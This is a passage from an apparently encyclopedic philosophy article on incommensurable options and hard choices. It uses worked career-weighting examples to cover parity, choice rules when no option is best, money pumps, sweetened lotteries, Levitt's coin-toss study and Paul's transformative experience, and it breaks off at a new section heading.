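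Most of the criticism concerns step 4, and Chang accepts that this step has exceptions. Suppose we can't compare one person's well-being with another's, so that one situation is better only if someone gains and nobody loses. If two people's levels are 10 and 9 in one situation and 9 and 10 in another, the two situations are incomparable. Raising the first person's level in the second situation from 9 to 10 makes that situation better than the first, so a small change has made incomparable situations comparable. Chang therefore restricts step 4 to cases where one consideration can be balanced against another.

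Boot (2008) argues in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* that this restriction assumes what Chang needs to prove. Boot scores three careers on salary and working environment.

| | Salary | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Career A | 10 | 5 |
| Career B | 5 | 10 |
| Career C | 1 | 5 |

C is worse than B on both counts, so comparing them requires no trade-off. But if C's salary rises by small steps, it eventually passes B's level of 5, and the comparison then requires a trade-off between salary and environment. B and C were comparable before this point, but that is no evidence that the trade-off is possible. One could start instead with a career that has a slightly higher salary than B and a much worse environment. But anyone who calls it worse than B has either already traded off the two goods or ignored the difference in salary as negligible.

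Boot's objection is strong against the example of the two careers but weaker against people who agree that *some* trade-offs between the goods are possible. Anyone who would give up one point of salary for five points of environment accepts that the two can be balanced. They may still say that larger trade-offs are impossible, but then they have to explain where the limit lies and why.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares the argument to a fallacy: a person with £1 isn't rich, and one more pound can't make someone rich who wasn't rich before, so a person with a million pounds isn't rich. The mistake is possible because "rich" is vague. If Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, and the zone of incomparability has a vague boundary, step 4 would seem as compelling as the claim about the pound and be as unreliable. If the boundary is sharp, step 4 contradicts its existence, so an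 opponent has no reason to grant the step. Henrik Andersson has likewise objected that step 4 begs the question.

Chang anticipated part of this objection and replied that "comparable" doesn't seem to come in degrees, whereas vague words such as "bald" do. Chang admitted that this might not be decisive, and relied mainly on the argument about Jack and Jill. Elson answers that this argument shows only that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative", and that the zone of incomparable artists could still have borderline cases at its edges. Elson's objection seems correct, though, as Elson says, it leaves open whether parity exists.

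On Chang's account, the difference in value between two items on a par isn't zero, but it doesn't favour either of them, much as the distance between London and Glasgow is 345 miles without being 345 miles *northwards*. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that the analogy fails because distance is a relation between two cities, whereas goodness is something one career can have more of than another. If the difference is in the kind of value and not the amount, parity sounds a lot like incomparability.

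### Permissible preferences and permissible weights

Another approach starts from what a reasonable person may prefer. Joshua Gert proposed that one option is better than another if it would be a mistake not to choose it. He represented an option's value as a range, from the weakest to the strongest preference for it that a person could reasonably have. On his rule, one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's.

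For the careers, the ranges would be 4.70 to 5.90 for Music, 4.90 to 5.30 for Law and 5.00 to 5.40 for Law+. The last two overlap, so on Gert's rule Law+ isn't better than Law, although it scores higher at every weight. Chang proves that the problem is general. An improved version of Music would be better than Music only if its whole range were above 5.90. It would then be better than Law as well, so no improvement to Music could pass the small-improvement test. Even two identical careers don't count as equally good under the rule, because their ranges overlap.

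A more complicated rule for comparing ranges avoids these results, but ranges still leave out too much. Suppose one career scores 5 at the lowest weight and 6 at the highest, while another scores 6 at the lowest and 5 at the highest. Both careers have a range of 5 to 6, yet each is better than the other at some weights.

Rabinowicz solves this by keeping the whole set of permissible preference orderings. One option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, the two are equally good if everyone is required to be indifferent between them, and they are on a par if a person may prefer either. The same idea works for *permissible weights*, the weightings a reasonable person could adopt without error. One career is better than another if it scores higher on every permissible weighting. The two are equally good if they score the same on every one, and on a par if some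 favour one career and some favour the other.

If every weight for achievement from 0.25 to 0.45 is permissible, Law+ is better than Law, and both are on a par with Music. This result depends on the limits of the range. If no reasonable person could give achievement a weight below 0.35, Music would be better at every permissible weight. So someone who says that the careers are on a par needs reasons for the limits, not just a feeling that many weights are possible.

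The model can also be defended against Broome's objections. Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz allow one option to be *almost* better than another, depending on how many of the permissible orderings favour it. Law+ then comes closer than Law to being better than Music, which is the gradation Broome found missing. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) shows how to add vagueness to the model. For example, it might be unclear whether a weight of 0.46 is permissible, even if 0.30 and 0.40 clearly are.

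The model gives an awkward result for a legal career with pleasure raised to 10. This career ties with Music at a weight of 0.45 and beats it at every other weight in the range. A reasonable person must therefore prefer it to Music or be indifferent, but may do either. On Rabinowicz's definitions, the legal career is at least as good as Music and Music is not at least as good as the legal career, yet the legal career is not better. Dorr and colleagues regard this as a contradiction and reject the analysis, while Rabinowicz seems willing to accept the result. Counting a career as better if it never scores lower and sometimes scores higher would avoid this case. The problem arises only at the exact edge of the range, so it matters more to a theory of what "better" means than to someone choosing a career.

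Chang's main objection to Gert's approach is that permissible preferences don't distinguish parity from incomparability, because a person may also prefer either of two incomparable options without making a mistake. Carlson tries to distinguish them by defining parity differently. Roughly, two options are on a par if neither is better and some third option is better than one of them and only just short of being better than the other. The legal career with pleasure at 10 is such an option, because it is better than Law and any career better than it would also be better than Music. On this definition, parity differs from incomparability because other options link the two careers, but someone who rejects the chaining argument may deny that such links make them comparable.

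### Evidence for each diagnosis

We can't tell which diagnosis is right from a range of weights alone, because the range means something different under each one. It could represent uncertainty about one correct weight, different ways of making "better" precise, or weights that different people may reasonably adopt. Someone who thinks the careers are incomparable may deny that any weighting captures how they compare.

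It makes sense to check for ignorance first, because it is common in career choices and is the only cause that new information could remove. If well-informed people still disagree and can defend their weights with reasons, permissible weights and parity fit the case better than vagueness does. Rough equality and parity are the hardest to tell apart, because defenders of both expect the same answers to the small-improvement test. The evidence in the table can favour one diagnosis over another but is not conclusive.

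| Diagnosis | What it predicts for Music and Law | What would count as evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One career is better or they tie exactly, even if nobody can tell which | The person's judgement settles as they learn more, and later information rarely reverses it |
| Vagueness | One career is better or they tie, but it is indefinite which | People who agree on all the facts treat the remaining dispute as one about words, and would accept a stipulated meaning of "better" |
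| Incomparability | No positive value relation holds between the careers | The person can compare careers when one is at least as good on every count, but can't make even lopsided trade-offs between goods |
| Rough equality | The careers are comparable, but only imprecisely | Small improvements to either career leave the choice open, larger ones settle it, and the imprecision remains when all the facts are known |
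| Parity | The careers are comparable by a fourth relation, despite large differences between them | The person can make many trade-offs between the same goods, and informed people give good reasons for different weights |

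## Choosing when no option is best

Someone who concludes that neither Music nor Law is better still has to choose between them. Under the usual rule, *optimising*, people should choose an option that is at least as good as every alternative. If the careers are incommensurable, neither meets that standard, so an optimiser can't justify choosing either.

Philosophers and economists have proposed several less demanding rules. To compare them, suppose that every weight on achievement in the earlier range of 0.25 to 0.45 is permissible. Suppose also that Teaching is available again, along with Management, a job running an orchestra. Management scores 6 for pleasure, 4 for friendship and 6 for achievement.

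| | Achievement weight 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 4.70 | 5.15 | 5.90 |
| Law | 5.30 | 5.15 | 4.90 |
| Management | 4.90 | 5.05 | 5.30 |
| Teaching | 4.00 | 4.30 | 4.80 |

### Rules that don't require a best option

*Maximality*, which Amartya Sen defended, lets a person choose an option if no available option is better. Sen illustrated it with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't rank them. Starving was worse than eating either haystack, so the ass should have eaten one. If "better" means scoring higher at every permissible weight, maximality rules out Teaching, which is worse than Music, Law and Management, and allows any of those three.

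Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which a person may choose an option only if it is best on at least one permissible weighting. Law is best when achievement's weight is below 0.325, and Music is best when the weight is above that. Management is never best, so Levi's rule forbids it. But the rule would allow Management if Music were the only alternative, because Management beats Music when achievement's weight is low. It would likewise allow Management if Law were the only alternative, because Management beats Law when the weight is high.

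Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, finds this pattern implausible and asks why an option that is acceptable against each rival alone should become unacceptable when both are available. One answer is that on every permissible weighting some other option is better than Management, though which one depends on the weighting. This answer is strong if the person thinks one weight is correct but doesn't know which, the kind of uncertainty Levi had in mind. Any average of the permissible weights is itself permissible, so someone who maximizes expected value would never choose Management, whatever probabilities they gave the different weights. The answer is weaker if Music and Law are on a par, since there is then no correct weight to discover and the person may see Management as a reasonable compromise.

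*Satisficing* means choosing an option that is good enough. An optimiser can agree that people should often stop looking for something better, because looking takes time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Slote and other defenders of satisficing also think that being content with a moderate amount of a good can express a virtue, even when it doesn't help the person get more in the long run.

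The difference matters when a better option is available without further sacrifice. If "good enough" means at least 4 at every permissible weight, a satisficer may choose Teaching despite having offers from an orchestra and a law firm that are both better at every weight. Contentment may be a good trait, but it doesn't seem to justify that choice. Which options are good enough also depends on the threshold. If it is 4.8, Law and Management are good enough at every weight, but Music falls short at the lowest weights.

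Chang's *comparativism* holds that a choice is justified only by a positive relation between the options, such as being better, equally good or on a par. A person may therefore choose either of two careers that are on a par. If the careers are incomparable, though, the person cannot rationally choose between them. In *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017), Chang says that people can only "plump" for one such option, and that plumping is not an exercise of reason.

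Chang thinks maximality seems sufficient only because "not worse" is ambiguous. It can mean that someone has weighed the reasons and found neither option worse, or that nobody could weigh them. Raz disagrees because he thinks a person can have good reasons for each of two incomparable options. He says that if a pear and a banana are incomparable desserts, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang objects that if your wanting the pear is relevant, you should have counted it when you compared the desserts, and if it isn't, bringing it in changes the question.

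That objection works if Raz needs the desire to make the pear the better choice. He could say instead that the reasons for eating the pear are enough to justify eating it, because no stronger reason counts against it. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone with two incomparable career offers. Both philosophers expect them to take one, but disagree about whether reason can support the choice.

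### Losing out through permitted swaps

Maximality and Levi's rule both allow a series of choices that leaves someone with a worse career than they started with. Suppose someone in Music switches to Law−, which is Law with its pleasure score cut from 5 to 4.5. Later they switch to Music−, which is Music with its pleasure score cut from 4 to 3.5. Neither switch is to a worse career, so the rules allow both. But Music− is worse than Music at every weight.

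The person might then pay a small sum to get Music back, and end up where they started but with less money. Or they might keep swapping, and after eight rounds Music's pleasure score would have fallen from 4 to 0 with no gain in return.

One reply is that nobody who treats careers like this can have a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who keeps switching is close to having no career at all, and that careers usually succeed only if people stick with them. According to the encyclopedia, *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* (Hsieh 2007) suggests that success may require people to adopt a favourable attitude towards the considerations that support their own career. After someone has spent ten years as a lawyer, the reasons for becoming a musician may no longer apply to them in the same way.

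This is a good reason to expect that few people will lose much by switching careers. But it doesn't show that the rules are harmless, because people can switch between some options, such as two holidays they have booked, without any loss of commitment. The example also stipulates that Music− has the scores given, including 9 for achievement.

Broome replies that choosing Law over Music is also choosing Law over any worse career in music. Someone who gave up Music for Law− has therefore already decided against Music−. They may change their mind, provided they repudiate the earlier choice. They might end up worse off than they could have been, but Broome denies that this is irrational in itself. He does find it puzzling for someone to endorse both decisions at once.

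The weights support him on this last point. Law− beats Music only if achievement's weight is below 0.3125, and Music− beats Law− only if it is above 0.325. No single weighting favours both swaps, so anyone who makes both has changed their weights or never settled on any. But someone who met Broome's condition by sincerely repudiating each choice before making the next could still lose all the pleasure in their career.

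### Commitments and binding plans

Chang distinguishes *given* reasons, which come from facts about the options, from *will-based* reasons, which people create by committing themselves to something. When the given reasons for two careers are on a par, a person can commit to some feature of one career, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That commitment gives them a new reason to choose philosophy, and they may then have most reason to become a philosopher. They can instead *drift* into a career, as Chang says many law students do, because it is the easiest path or would please their parents. Chang regards drifting as rational too.

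Chang answers the worry that creating a reason by willing it is too easy by saying that the given reasons limit this power, so nobody can will themselves a reason to commit murder. A musician who has committed to Music has a reason to refuse Law−, and refusing would stop the series of swaps before it began. But Chang also says that a commitment doesn't bind anyone later, and that a person who has second thoughts can undo it the next moment. Will-based reasons therefore explain why committed people stay where they are, but they don't protect drifters or people whose commitments keep changing.

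Edward McClennen's idea of *resolute choice* offers more protection. A person adopts a plan and treats it as binding on their later choices. For example, they could resolve never to accept an option worse than one they have already given up. They could still swap Music for Law−, but would then refuse Music−. They can follow this plan without deciding whether music or law is better.

Under this plan, what a person may choose depends on their past. Suppose two people have Law− and are each offered Music−. The one who used to have Music must refuse the offer, while the other may accept, even though they now face the same choice. Someone who thinks only the future should matter will find this arbitrary. A resolute chooser can reply that they are trying to avoid a bad series of choices, and that the series includes the choices already made.

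### What money pumps establish

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson argues that rational preferences must be complete, partly because people with incomplete preferences can make a series of swaps like these. The stamp collector preferred each new stamp to the last, but someone with no preference between Music and Law− can keep Music. The basic case therefore shows that incomplete preferences *allow* a person to make swaps that guarantee a loss, but not that such preferences lead anyone to do so.

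Gustafsson needs further assumptions to conclude that the preferences are irrational. One is that a series of rationally permissible choices should never leave someone who knew what was on offer with something worse than they could have kept. Another, which he calls *decision-tree separability*, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point. Broome rejects the first assumption, and resolute choosers reject the second.

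Separability is attractive because people often make mistakes by dwelling on the past, such as staying in a bad job because of the years they have already spent on it. But giving up Music for Law− seems relevant in a different way. If a person's values didn't settle the choice, their decision may be all that determines how they now weigh achievement against friendship. The argument gives people with incomplete preferences a reason to keep track of what they have given up, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they must have a preference between every two careers.

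### Sweetened lotteries

Incommensurability causes a different problem when the options are risky. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) describes a choice between two lotteries that depend on the same coin toss. In a version with careers, Music+ is Music with half a point more pleasure, the same improvement that turns Law into Law+. Music+ is not better than Law, and Law+ is not better than Music.

| | Heads | Tails |
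|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | Music | Law |
| Sweetened lottery | Law+ | Music+ |

If a person looks at their *prospects*, the sweetened lottery seems clearly better, because both lotteries offer an even chance of a career in music or in law and the sweetened one adds half a point of pleasure either way. But if they look at the *outcome* for each side of the coin, they already know that the sweetened lottery won't give them anything better than the plain one would have. If the coin lands heads they get Law+ instead of Music, and if it lands tails they get Music+ instead of Law.

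Hare thinks people should take the sweetened lottery. One argument for this uses a third lottery, which gives Music+ on heads and Law+ on tails. This lottery is better than the plain one however the coin lands. It also gives the same chances of the same careers as the sweetened lottery, and it shouldn't matter which side of the coin goes with which career. So the sweetened lottery must be better than the plain one too.

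Ralf Bader reaches the same conclusion in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) using the principle of *stochastic dominance*. Roughly, one lottery is better than another if it offers at least as great a chance of reaching every level of value, and a greater chance of reaching some level. Bader argues that the principle applies even if some outcomes can't be compared.

On the other side, Miriam Schoenfield, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield think a person may take either lottery. They appeal to versions of a principle Hare calls *Recognition*: if you would have no preference between what the two options give you, whichever way the coin lands, you may choose either. Schoenfield objects that requiring people to take the sweetened lottery would make them act in a way they are certain won't improve the value of what they get, and she accuses her opponents of having a fetish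 for expected value. Bader replies that stochastic dominance doesn't depend on expected value, so people can accept it whatever their attitude to risk.

Lederman gives a further reason to reject Recognition. Deferentialism, which Lederman regards as the best-developed theory supporting the principle, has a strange implication for a collector who has no settled way of trading marbles against matchsticks. The collector could turn down a coin toss that would win 100 matchsticks on heads and lose one on tails, even though no marbles are at stake. That seems a serious drawback for a principle about choices between different kinds of good. The case for the plain lottery also depends on pairing the careers by sides of the coin, and it is hard to see why that pairing should matter.

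The debate is not settled, and some of the puzzle's lessons are more general. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Ryan Doody builds on the puzzle to argue that no theory of choice for people with such ambivalent preferences can meet all of a small set of conditions, each plausible on its own.

### Two arguments from dominance

The earlier table contains a related puzzle. Suppose someone in Management could toss a coin to decide between Music and Law. The average of the Music and Law scores is 0.1 higher than the Management score at every permissible weight, so the toss seems better than staying in Management. But neither Music nor Law is better than Management, so how could a chance of getting one or the other be better?

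According to *Negative Dominance*, one lottery is better than another only if at least one possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Lederman shows that this principle is hard to combine with incommensurability, even for someone who uses no weights.

Suppose we measure achievement and happiness relative to a person's current life, so that (4, −2) means 4 more achievement and 2 less happiness. Assume that neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) is better than the current life. Assume also that a gamble whose outcomes differ in only one good is exactly as good as its average outcome. Finally, assume *Independence*, which implies that replacing part of a gamble with something equally good doesn't change how good the whole gamble is.

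1. An even chance of gaining or losing 4 points of achievement is as good as the current life, and the same goes for happiness. A roll of a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4) is therefore also as good as the current life.
2. Now add 4 points of happiness to (−4, 0) and 4 points of achievement to (0, −4), which makes them (−4, 4) and (4, −4). The die roll is now better than the current life.
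3. Two of its results, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in achievement and average (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in happiness and average (4, −2). The improved die roll is therefore as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2).
4. So the coin toss is better than the current life. But neither of its outcomes is, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

Someone who believes in incommensurable lives must therefore give up one of the principles. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and rejects Independence. The theory still values a gamble at its average if the person can rank all its prizes, but not a toss between prizes they can't rank.

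In the corrected 2024 version of the marbles paper, Lederman is not fully satisfied with either response to the puzzle, and treats it as only weak evidence that all lives are comparable. Friendship and achievement make a life better, whereas a chance of friendship is good in a different sense. People may disagree about what a casino bet is worth even when it is clear which of two piles of dollar bills is worth more. Similarly, we may learn little about lives themselves from the difficulty of ranking gambles over them.

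In *Share the Sugar* (2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears give a related argument about choices that affect more than one person. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so even if the artist's life is slightly improved. A coin toss decides the careers of two people, Ann and Ben.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
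| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist, Ben a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both have the improved artist's life | Both are bankers |

Both lotteries give each person an even chance of either career, but Lottery 2 improves the artist's life, so it gives both people better prospects. A principle called *Personal Good* implies that Lottery 2 is therefore better overall. But no outcome of Lottery 2 seems better than any outcome of Lottery 1. One banker and one artist is incomparable with two bankers, because the only difference is which of two incomparable lives one person has. It is also incomparable with two artists, even if their lives are slightly improved. Negative Dominance therefore implies that Lottery 2 is not better.

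In the 2024 version of Tarsney and colleagues' paper, Spears took the result as an argument against incomparability, Lederman rejected Negative Dominance and Tarsney rejected Personal Good. One reason to doubt Personal Good is that people get no benefit from how their lives *might* have turned out, so it is unclear whether a lottery can be good for anyone. Negative Dominance and Personal Good also conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even if all lives are comparable. Since one of them must be rejected in those cases, rejecting it here may be a smaller loss than it first appears.

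Someone who thinks in terms of permissible weights would most naturally reject Negative Dominance. On any weighting that ranks the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, two improved artists are better than one of each, and on any other weighting, two bankers are. So on every weighting, *some* outcome of Lottery 2 beats both outcomes of Lottery 1, although which one depends on the weighting. Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker version of Negative Dominance that requires only this. The same reasoning explains how a toss between Music and Law could be better than Management, since at every permissible weight at least one of the two careers is better.

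Someone who thinks no weighting captures how the lives compare can't use this solution. The solution also rules out Recognition, because anyone who accepts Recognition must also accept Negative Dominance.

### Levitt's coin tosses

Chang thinks tossing a coin is a reasonable way to choose between equally good options but not between careers on a par. In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt reports an experiment in which people struggling with a serious decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, visited a website that tossed a virtual coin for them. The site recorded more than 20,000 tosses, and Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

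Many people ignored the coin toss, but those whose toss favored a change were still about 25% more likely to make one than those whose toss favored carrying on as before. For important decisions, people who made a change were considerably happier at both follow-ups. That comparison alone can't show that changing made them happier, because people with better prospects may have been more willing to change. But the toss was random, and people whose toss favored a change were also happier after six months. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

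The random toss lets researchers estimate the effect of changing even though many people disobeyed the coin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of people who got heads made a change, compared with 40% of those who got tails, and that the heads group was 0.1 points happier on average. If the coin affected happiness only by affecting decisions, those 0.1 points came from the extra 10% who changed, so changing made them 1 point happier on average. This estimate applies only to people whose decision depended on the coin, not to those who would have quit their jobs, or stayed, whichever way it landed.

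The participants had also selected themselves. People who ask a website whether to leave their job may already be leaning towards leaving and want permission, so the result may not apply to someone who is evenly torn. Some participants didn't answer the later surveys, and those who were pleased with a change may have been more likely to reply. Participants also reported their own decisions and happiness, and someone who has just ended a relationship has a motive to believe it was the right choice. Levitt surveyed some participants' friends and relatives as a check, but these people may have been repeating what the participants told them.

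Even a perfectly reliable result would be weak evidence about careers on a par. Willingness to toss a coin doesn't show that the options are on a par, or even that the person has no preference. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) traced deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Many of Levitt's participants may not have known which option would make them happier. Happiness is also only one of the goods at stake, so a career that makes someone happier could still be on a par with one that offers more achievement.

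The experiment is more useful as evidence about a bias. If people who were unsure tended to gain from changing, they may have been giving too much weight to what they already had. A lawyer who can't decide whether to leave law for music could check for this bias by asking which career they would choose if they had neither.

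## Choices that change the person who makes them

A lawyer considering a career in music needs some idea of what each career is like to judge which they would choose if they had neither. They may know legal work well but have never lived as a musician, and doing so might change how much they care about friendship or achievement. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that choices like this fall outside the ordinary theory of rational choice.

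### Vampires and parents

An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, gives Paul's example of durian, a fruit that people tend to either love or despise. Someone who has never tried durian can't learn from this how it will taste to them. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes a person's core preferences, values or goals. Trying durian is unlikely to do that, but some experiences transform people in both ways.

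Paul gives the example of an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and tell you they love it. But you can't imagine what it is like from their descriptions, and they now judge their lives by vampire standards, which you don't share. A more everyday example is having a first child. Paul thinks nobody can know beforehand what that is like, and parents often reorganise their lives around the child.

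Critics reply that people can learn a lot about parenthood in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman points to people who have looked after a much younger sibling, and Amy Kind argues that someone with a good imagination can work up from babysitting to parenthood. Paul answers that if earlier experience taught someone what parenthood is like, having a child wouldn't be epistemically transformative for them. Her answer is consistent, but it means we can't tell from the choice alone whether her argument applies. Someone whose mother played in an orchestra may already know most of what they need to know about Music, while another equally talented applicant doesn't.

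### Paul's argument

The *subjective value* of an outcome is the value of living through it. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, set out Paul's argument in four premises:

1. Someone facing a transformative choice can't know the subjective value of at least one outcome.
2. Subjective value plays the central role in the choice.
3. If both of these are true, the person can't rank the options.
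4. If the person can't rank the options, the choice can't be rational.

Paul concludes that reason can't support either having a child or remaining childless if the person bases the choice on what each life would be like. She doesn't conclude that having a child is irrational, and she allows that a king who wants a child only because he needs an heir could choose rationally.

The fourth premise conflicts with maximality, which lets a person choose without a complete ranking. But maximality doesn't help someone who has no idea what a life in music is like, because they can't tell whether a better option is available. The more promising replies concern the first three premises.

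### Probabilities over one's own values

People often choose sensibly without knowing how things will turn out. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, proposes treating ignorance of one's own values like ignorance of the weather. If you have never eaten Vegemite, you don't know how much you would value eating it, but you can list some possible values and give each a probability. You don't need to imagine the taste to do this, because the possible values are numbers.

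The same method works for Music. Suppose its scores for friendship and achievement are fixed at 3 and 9, but the person can't tell how much pleasure they would get from performing for a living. With a weight of 1 on every good, Law totals 15.

| Music's pleasure score | Probability | Music's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 19 |
| Expected value | | 16 |

Music's expected total is one point higher than Law's. If the lowest score had a probability of 0.5 and the highest a probability of 0.1, Music's expected total would be 14.8 and Law would be better.

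Other people's reports can supply the probabilities. In Pettigrew's example, a survey of a population you belong to finds that 70% of people assign a high value to being a parent. Without other evidence, you might be 70% confident that you would too. Paul objects that choosing this way is inauthentic because the evidence is about other people. Pettigrew replies that you are using their reports to find out about yourself. Unlike someone who merely deferred to the majority, you would stop relying on the reports if you learned that the people surveyed had completely different values from yours in every other part of life.

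If Paul's objection counts against surveys about parenthood, it seems to count against a doctor's advice to exercise too, since that also rests on evidence about other people. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson have also argued that someone can choose rationally about an experience without knowing what it is like. The more practical difficulty is finding the right comparison group. Sarah Moss imagines that half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know whether they will have an epidural can't rely on the one-half figure. An applicant to a conservatoire has the same problem if they don't know whether they resemble the musicians who flourish or those who burn out.

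Another objection to the table is that it lists only outcomes the person has thought of. Katie Steele and Stefánsson argue that someone facing a transformative choice should expect their *awareness* to grow, meaning they will come to recognise possibilities they can't yet describe. Steele and Stefánsson think principles of rational choice can be extended to cover this.

One simple way to allow for unforeseen outcomes is to add a row for them. If that row has a probability of 0.1 and the others shrink in proportion, Music stays ahead as long as the total scores of the unforeseen outcomes average more than 6 points. If the row has a probability of 0.5, they have to average more than 14. A very rough guess at that average is therefore enough for a person who thinks they have missed only a little. Paul's first premise remains a serious problem for someone who thinks they have missed half of what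 could happen, because they need a better guess.

### How much the unknown value matters

Reuter and Messerli accept Paul's first premise but dispute the second. In their example, Mary is deciding whether to have a child. Her partner's wishes count for 40% of the decision, money for 35% and what parenthood would be like for 25%. Her partner very much wants a child, and the financial considerations are evenly balanced. Before counting what parenthood would be like, having a child scores 0.575 and remaining childless scores 0.175. Even if Mary would hate being a parent, that would add only 0.25 to the childless option, for a total of 0.425, so having a child scores higher whatever parenthood is like.

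The unknown value is certain to leave the ranking open only if it has at least half the weight. If it has less, the known considerations can settle the ranking, but only if they favour one side by enough. They don't in the table above, where Music has 12 points before pleasure is counted and Law has 15 in total. Law ranks higher if Music's pleasure score is below 3 and lower if it is above 3.

Reuter and Messerli asked 53 people without children to rate the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10, to find out how much weight people give to what parenthood would be like. Imagining the experience came fourth with 7.68, behind discussing it with a partner (8.66), costs (8.26) and fit with other life goals (7.85), although the differences between these four were not statistically significant. Imagining the experience received 17% of the total weight on average. It came second in a scenario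 about becoming a vampire, and first in one where people had to choose between an unknown planet and life on Earth under alien rule.

Reuter and Messerli then considered all 32 ways in which the other five considerations could each favour or oppose having a child. On average, the known considerations settled the choice in about 65% of the combinations. Only 6 of the 53 people had less than an even chance of a rational choice. For the alien scenario, the average was 59%.

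These percentages probably make such choices look easier than they are. Six equally weighted considerations would each get about 17%, so the low weight partly reflects the length of the list. Two of the items, discussing the choice with a partner and reading about it, are ways of deciding, not things that make a life go well. The model also treats all 32 combinations as equally likely, but for people who agonise over having a child, the other considerations often nearly balance.

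The weights pose a deeper problem because, as swing weighting makes clear, how much a good should count depends on how far it could vary between the options. Someone who can't imagine the best and worst of parenthood doesn't know that range, so they can't be sure that 25% is enough. Mary's example shows that Paul's conclusion can't hold for every transformative choice, but the ratings are much weaker evidence that it fails for most of them.

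Pluralists have a further reason to think that a person can know part of the value of such a choice in advance. If friendship and achievement are good for a person in themselves, someone can estimate how much of each a career offers by talking to people in that career. Hedonists lack this reason because they think the whole value of a life lies in how it feels.

### Choosing for the sake of discovery

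Paul suggests that people decide by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, rather than by tossing a coin or asking how good it would feel. A person might choose to have a child because they want that discovery, whether or not it turns out to be pleasant.

Paul's appeal to the value of discovery describes some choices well, such as spending a year abroad. But nobody would choose a life of agony just to learn what it is like, so a person still has to weigh discovery against the other goods at stake, including those whose value they don't know. The appeal to discovery also helps less when both options are new. A student who has never worked as a musician or a lawyer would discover something in either career, and would have to decide which discovery they value more. In Reuter and Messerli's experiment, openness to becoming a different person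 was the highest-rated consideration only for becoming a vampire, so most people may not think of parenthood in Paul's way.

### Two weightings and no neutral one

Personal transformation would make it hard to choose between lives even if everyone knew exactly what each life was like. Suppose someone now gives pleasure a weight of 0.2, friendship 0.55 and achievement 0.25. They know that years in an orchestra would change their weights to 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, while a career in law would leave the weights unchanged.

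| | Music | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Present weights | 4.70 | 5.30 |
| Weights after years in music | 5.90 | 4.90 |

Suppose someone choosing between Law and Music now thinks that Law is better. They will go on thinking so if they choose Law, but will come to think that Music was better if they choose Music. Both ways of weighing the goods may be permissible. Neither the person's present judgement nor their later satisfaction is a neutral test of the choice, because each depends on one of the two weightings.

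Pettigrew's solution is to give weights to the selves as well as to the goods. The value of an outcome is the weighted sum of how good it is by the person's values at each time in their life, past, present and future. For simplicity, we can ignore the past and give a share β of the weight to the present self and the rest to one later self. Music then scores 4.70β + 5.90(1 − β). Law scores 5.30, because someone who chose it would have the same values throughout. Music is better if β is less than a half.

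The person now needs to know how much each self should count. Giving every year equal weight would favour the later self. If the change came after 5 years of a 40-year career, β would be one-eighth and Music would score 5.75.

Pettigrew considers giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values. This would let a left-wing voter discount the opinions of a right-wing future self, and it would answer the worry that people who defer to values they don't hold are choosing inauthentically. But it would also make people too reluctant to make choices that would change their values. A person who values friends over family might decide not to adopt a child just because parents' values are so different from their own, and Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong in that case. Asking which values the person would *like* to have doesn't help, because they may now be glad that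 they put friends first, and be equally glad as a parent that they put family first.

In a later book, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew treats the choice as a problem of doing well by a group of selves. As Crockett notes, choosing for future selves is like dividing resources between different people, which requires comparing value between minds. In the orchestra example, the result depends on how that comparison is made. The weights add up to 1 both before and after the change, so if achievement counts for more, friendship has to count for less. But the musician might care about friendship as much as before and care more about everything else. Keeping friendship's weight at 0.55 and raising the other two in proportion would raise Music's later score from 5.90 to 9.27. Music would then be better unless the present self's scores counted for more than about 87% of the total.

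The musician would rank Music above Law on either scale, so their choices between careers wouldn't reveal which scale was right. Pettigrew's formula is still useful because it makes people state how much each self counts, but it can't give an answer until they have also decided how to compare the selves.

### Aspiration, opting and drifting

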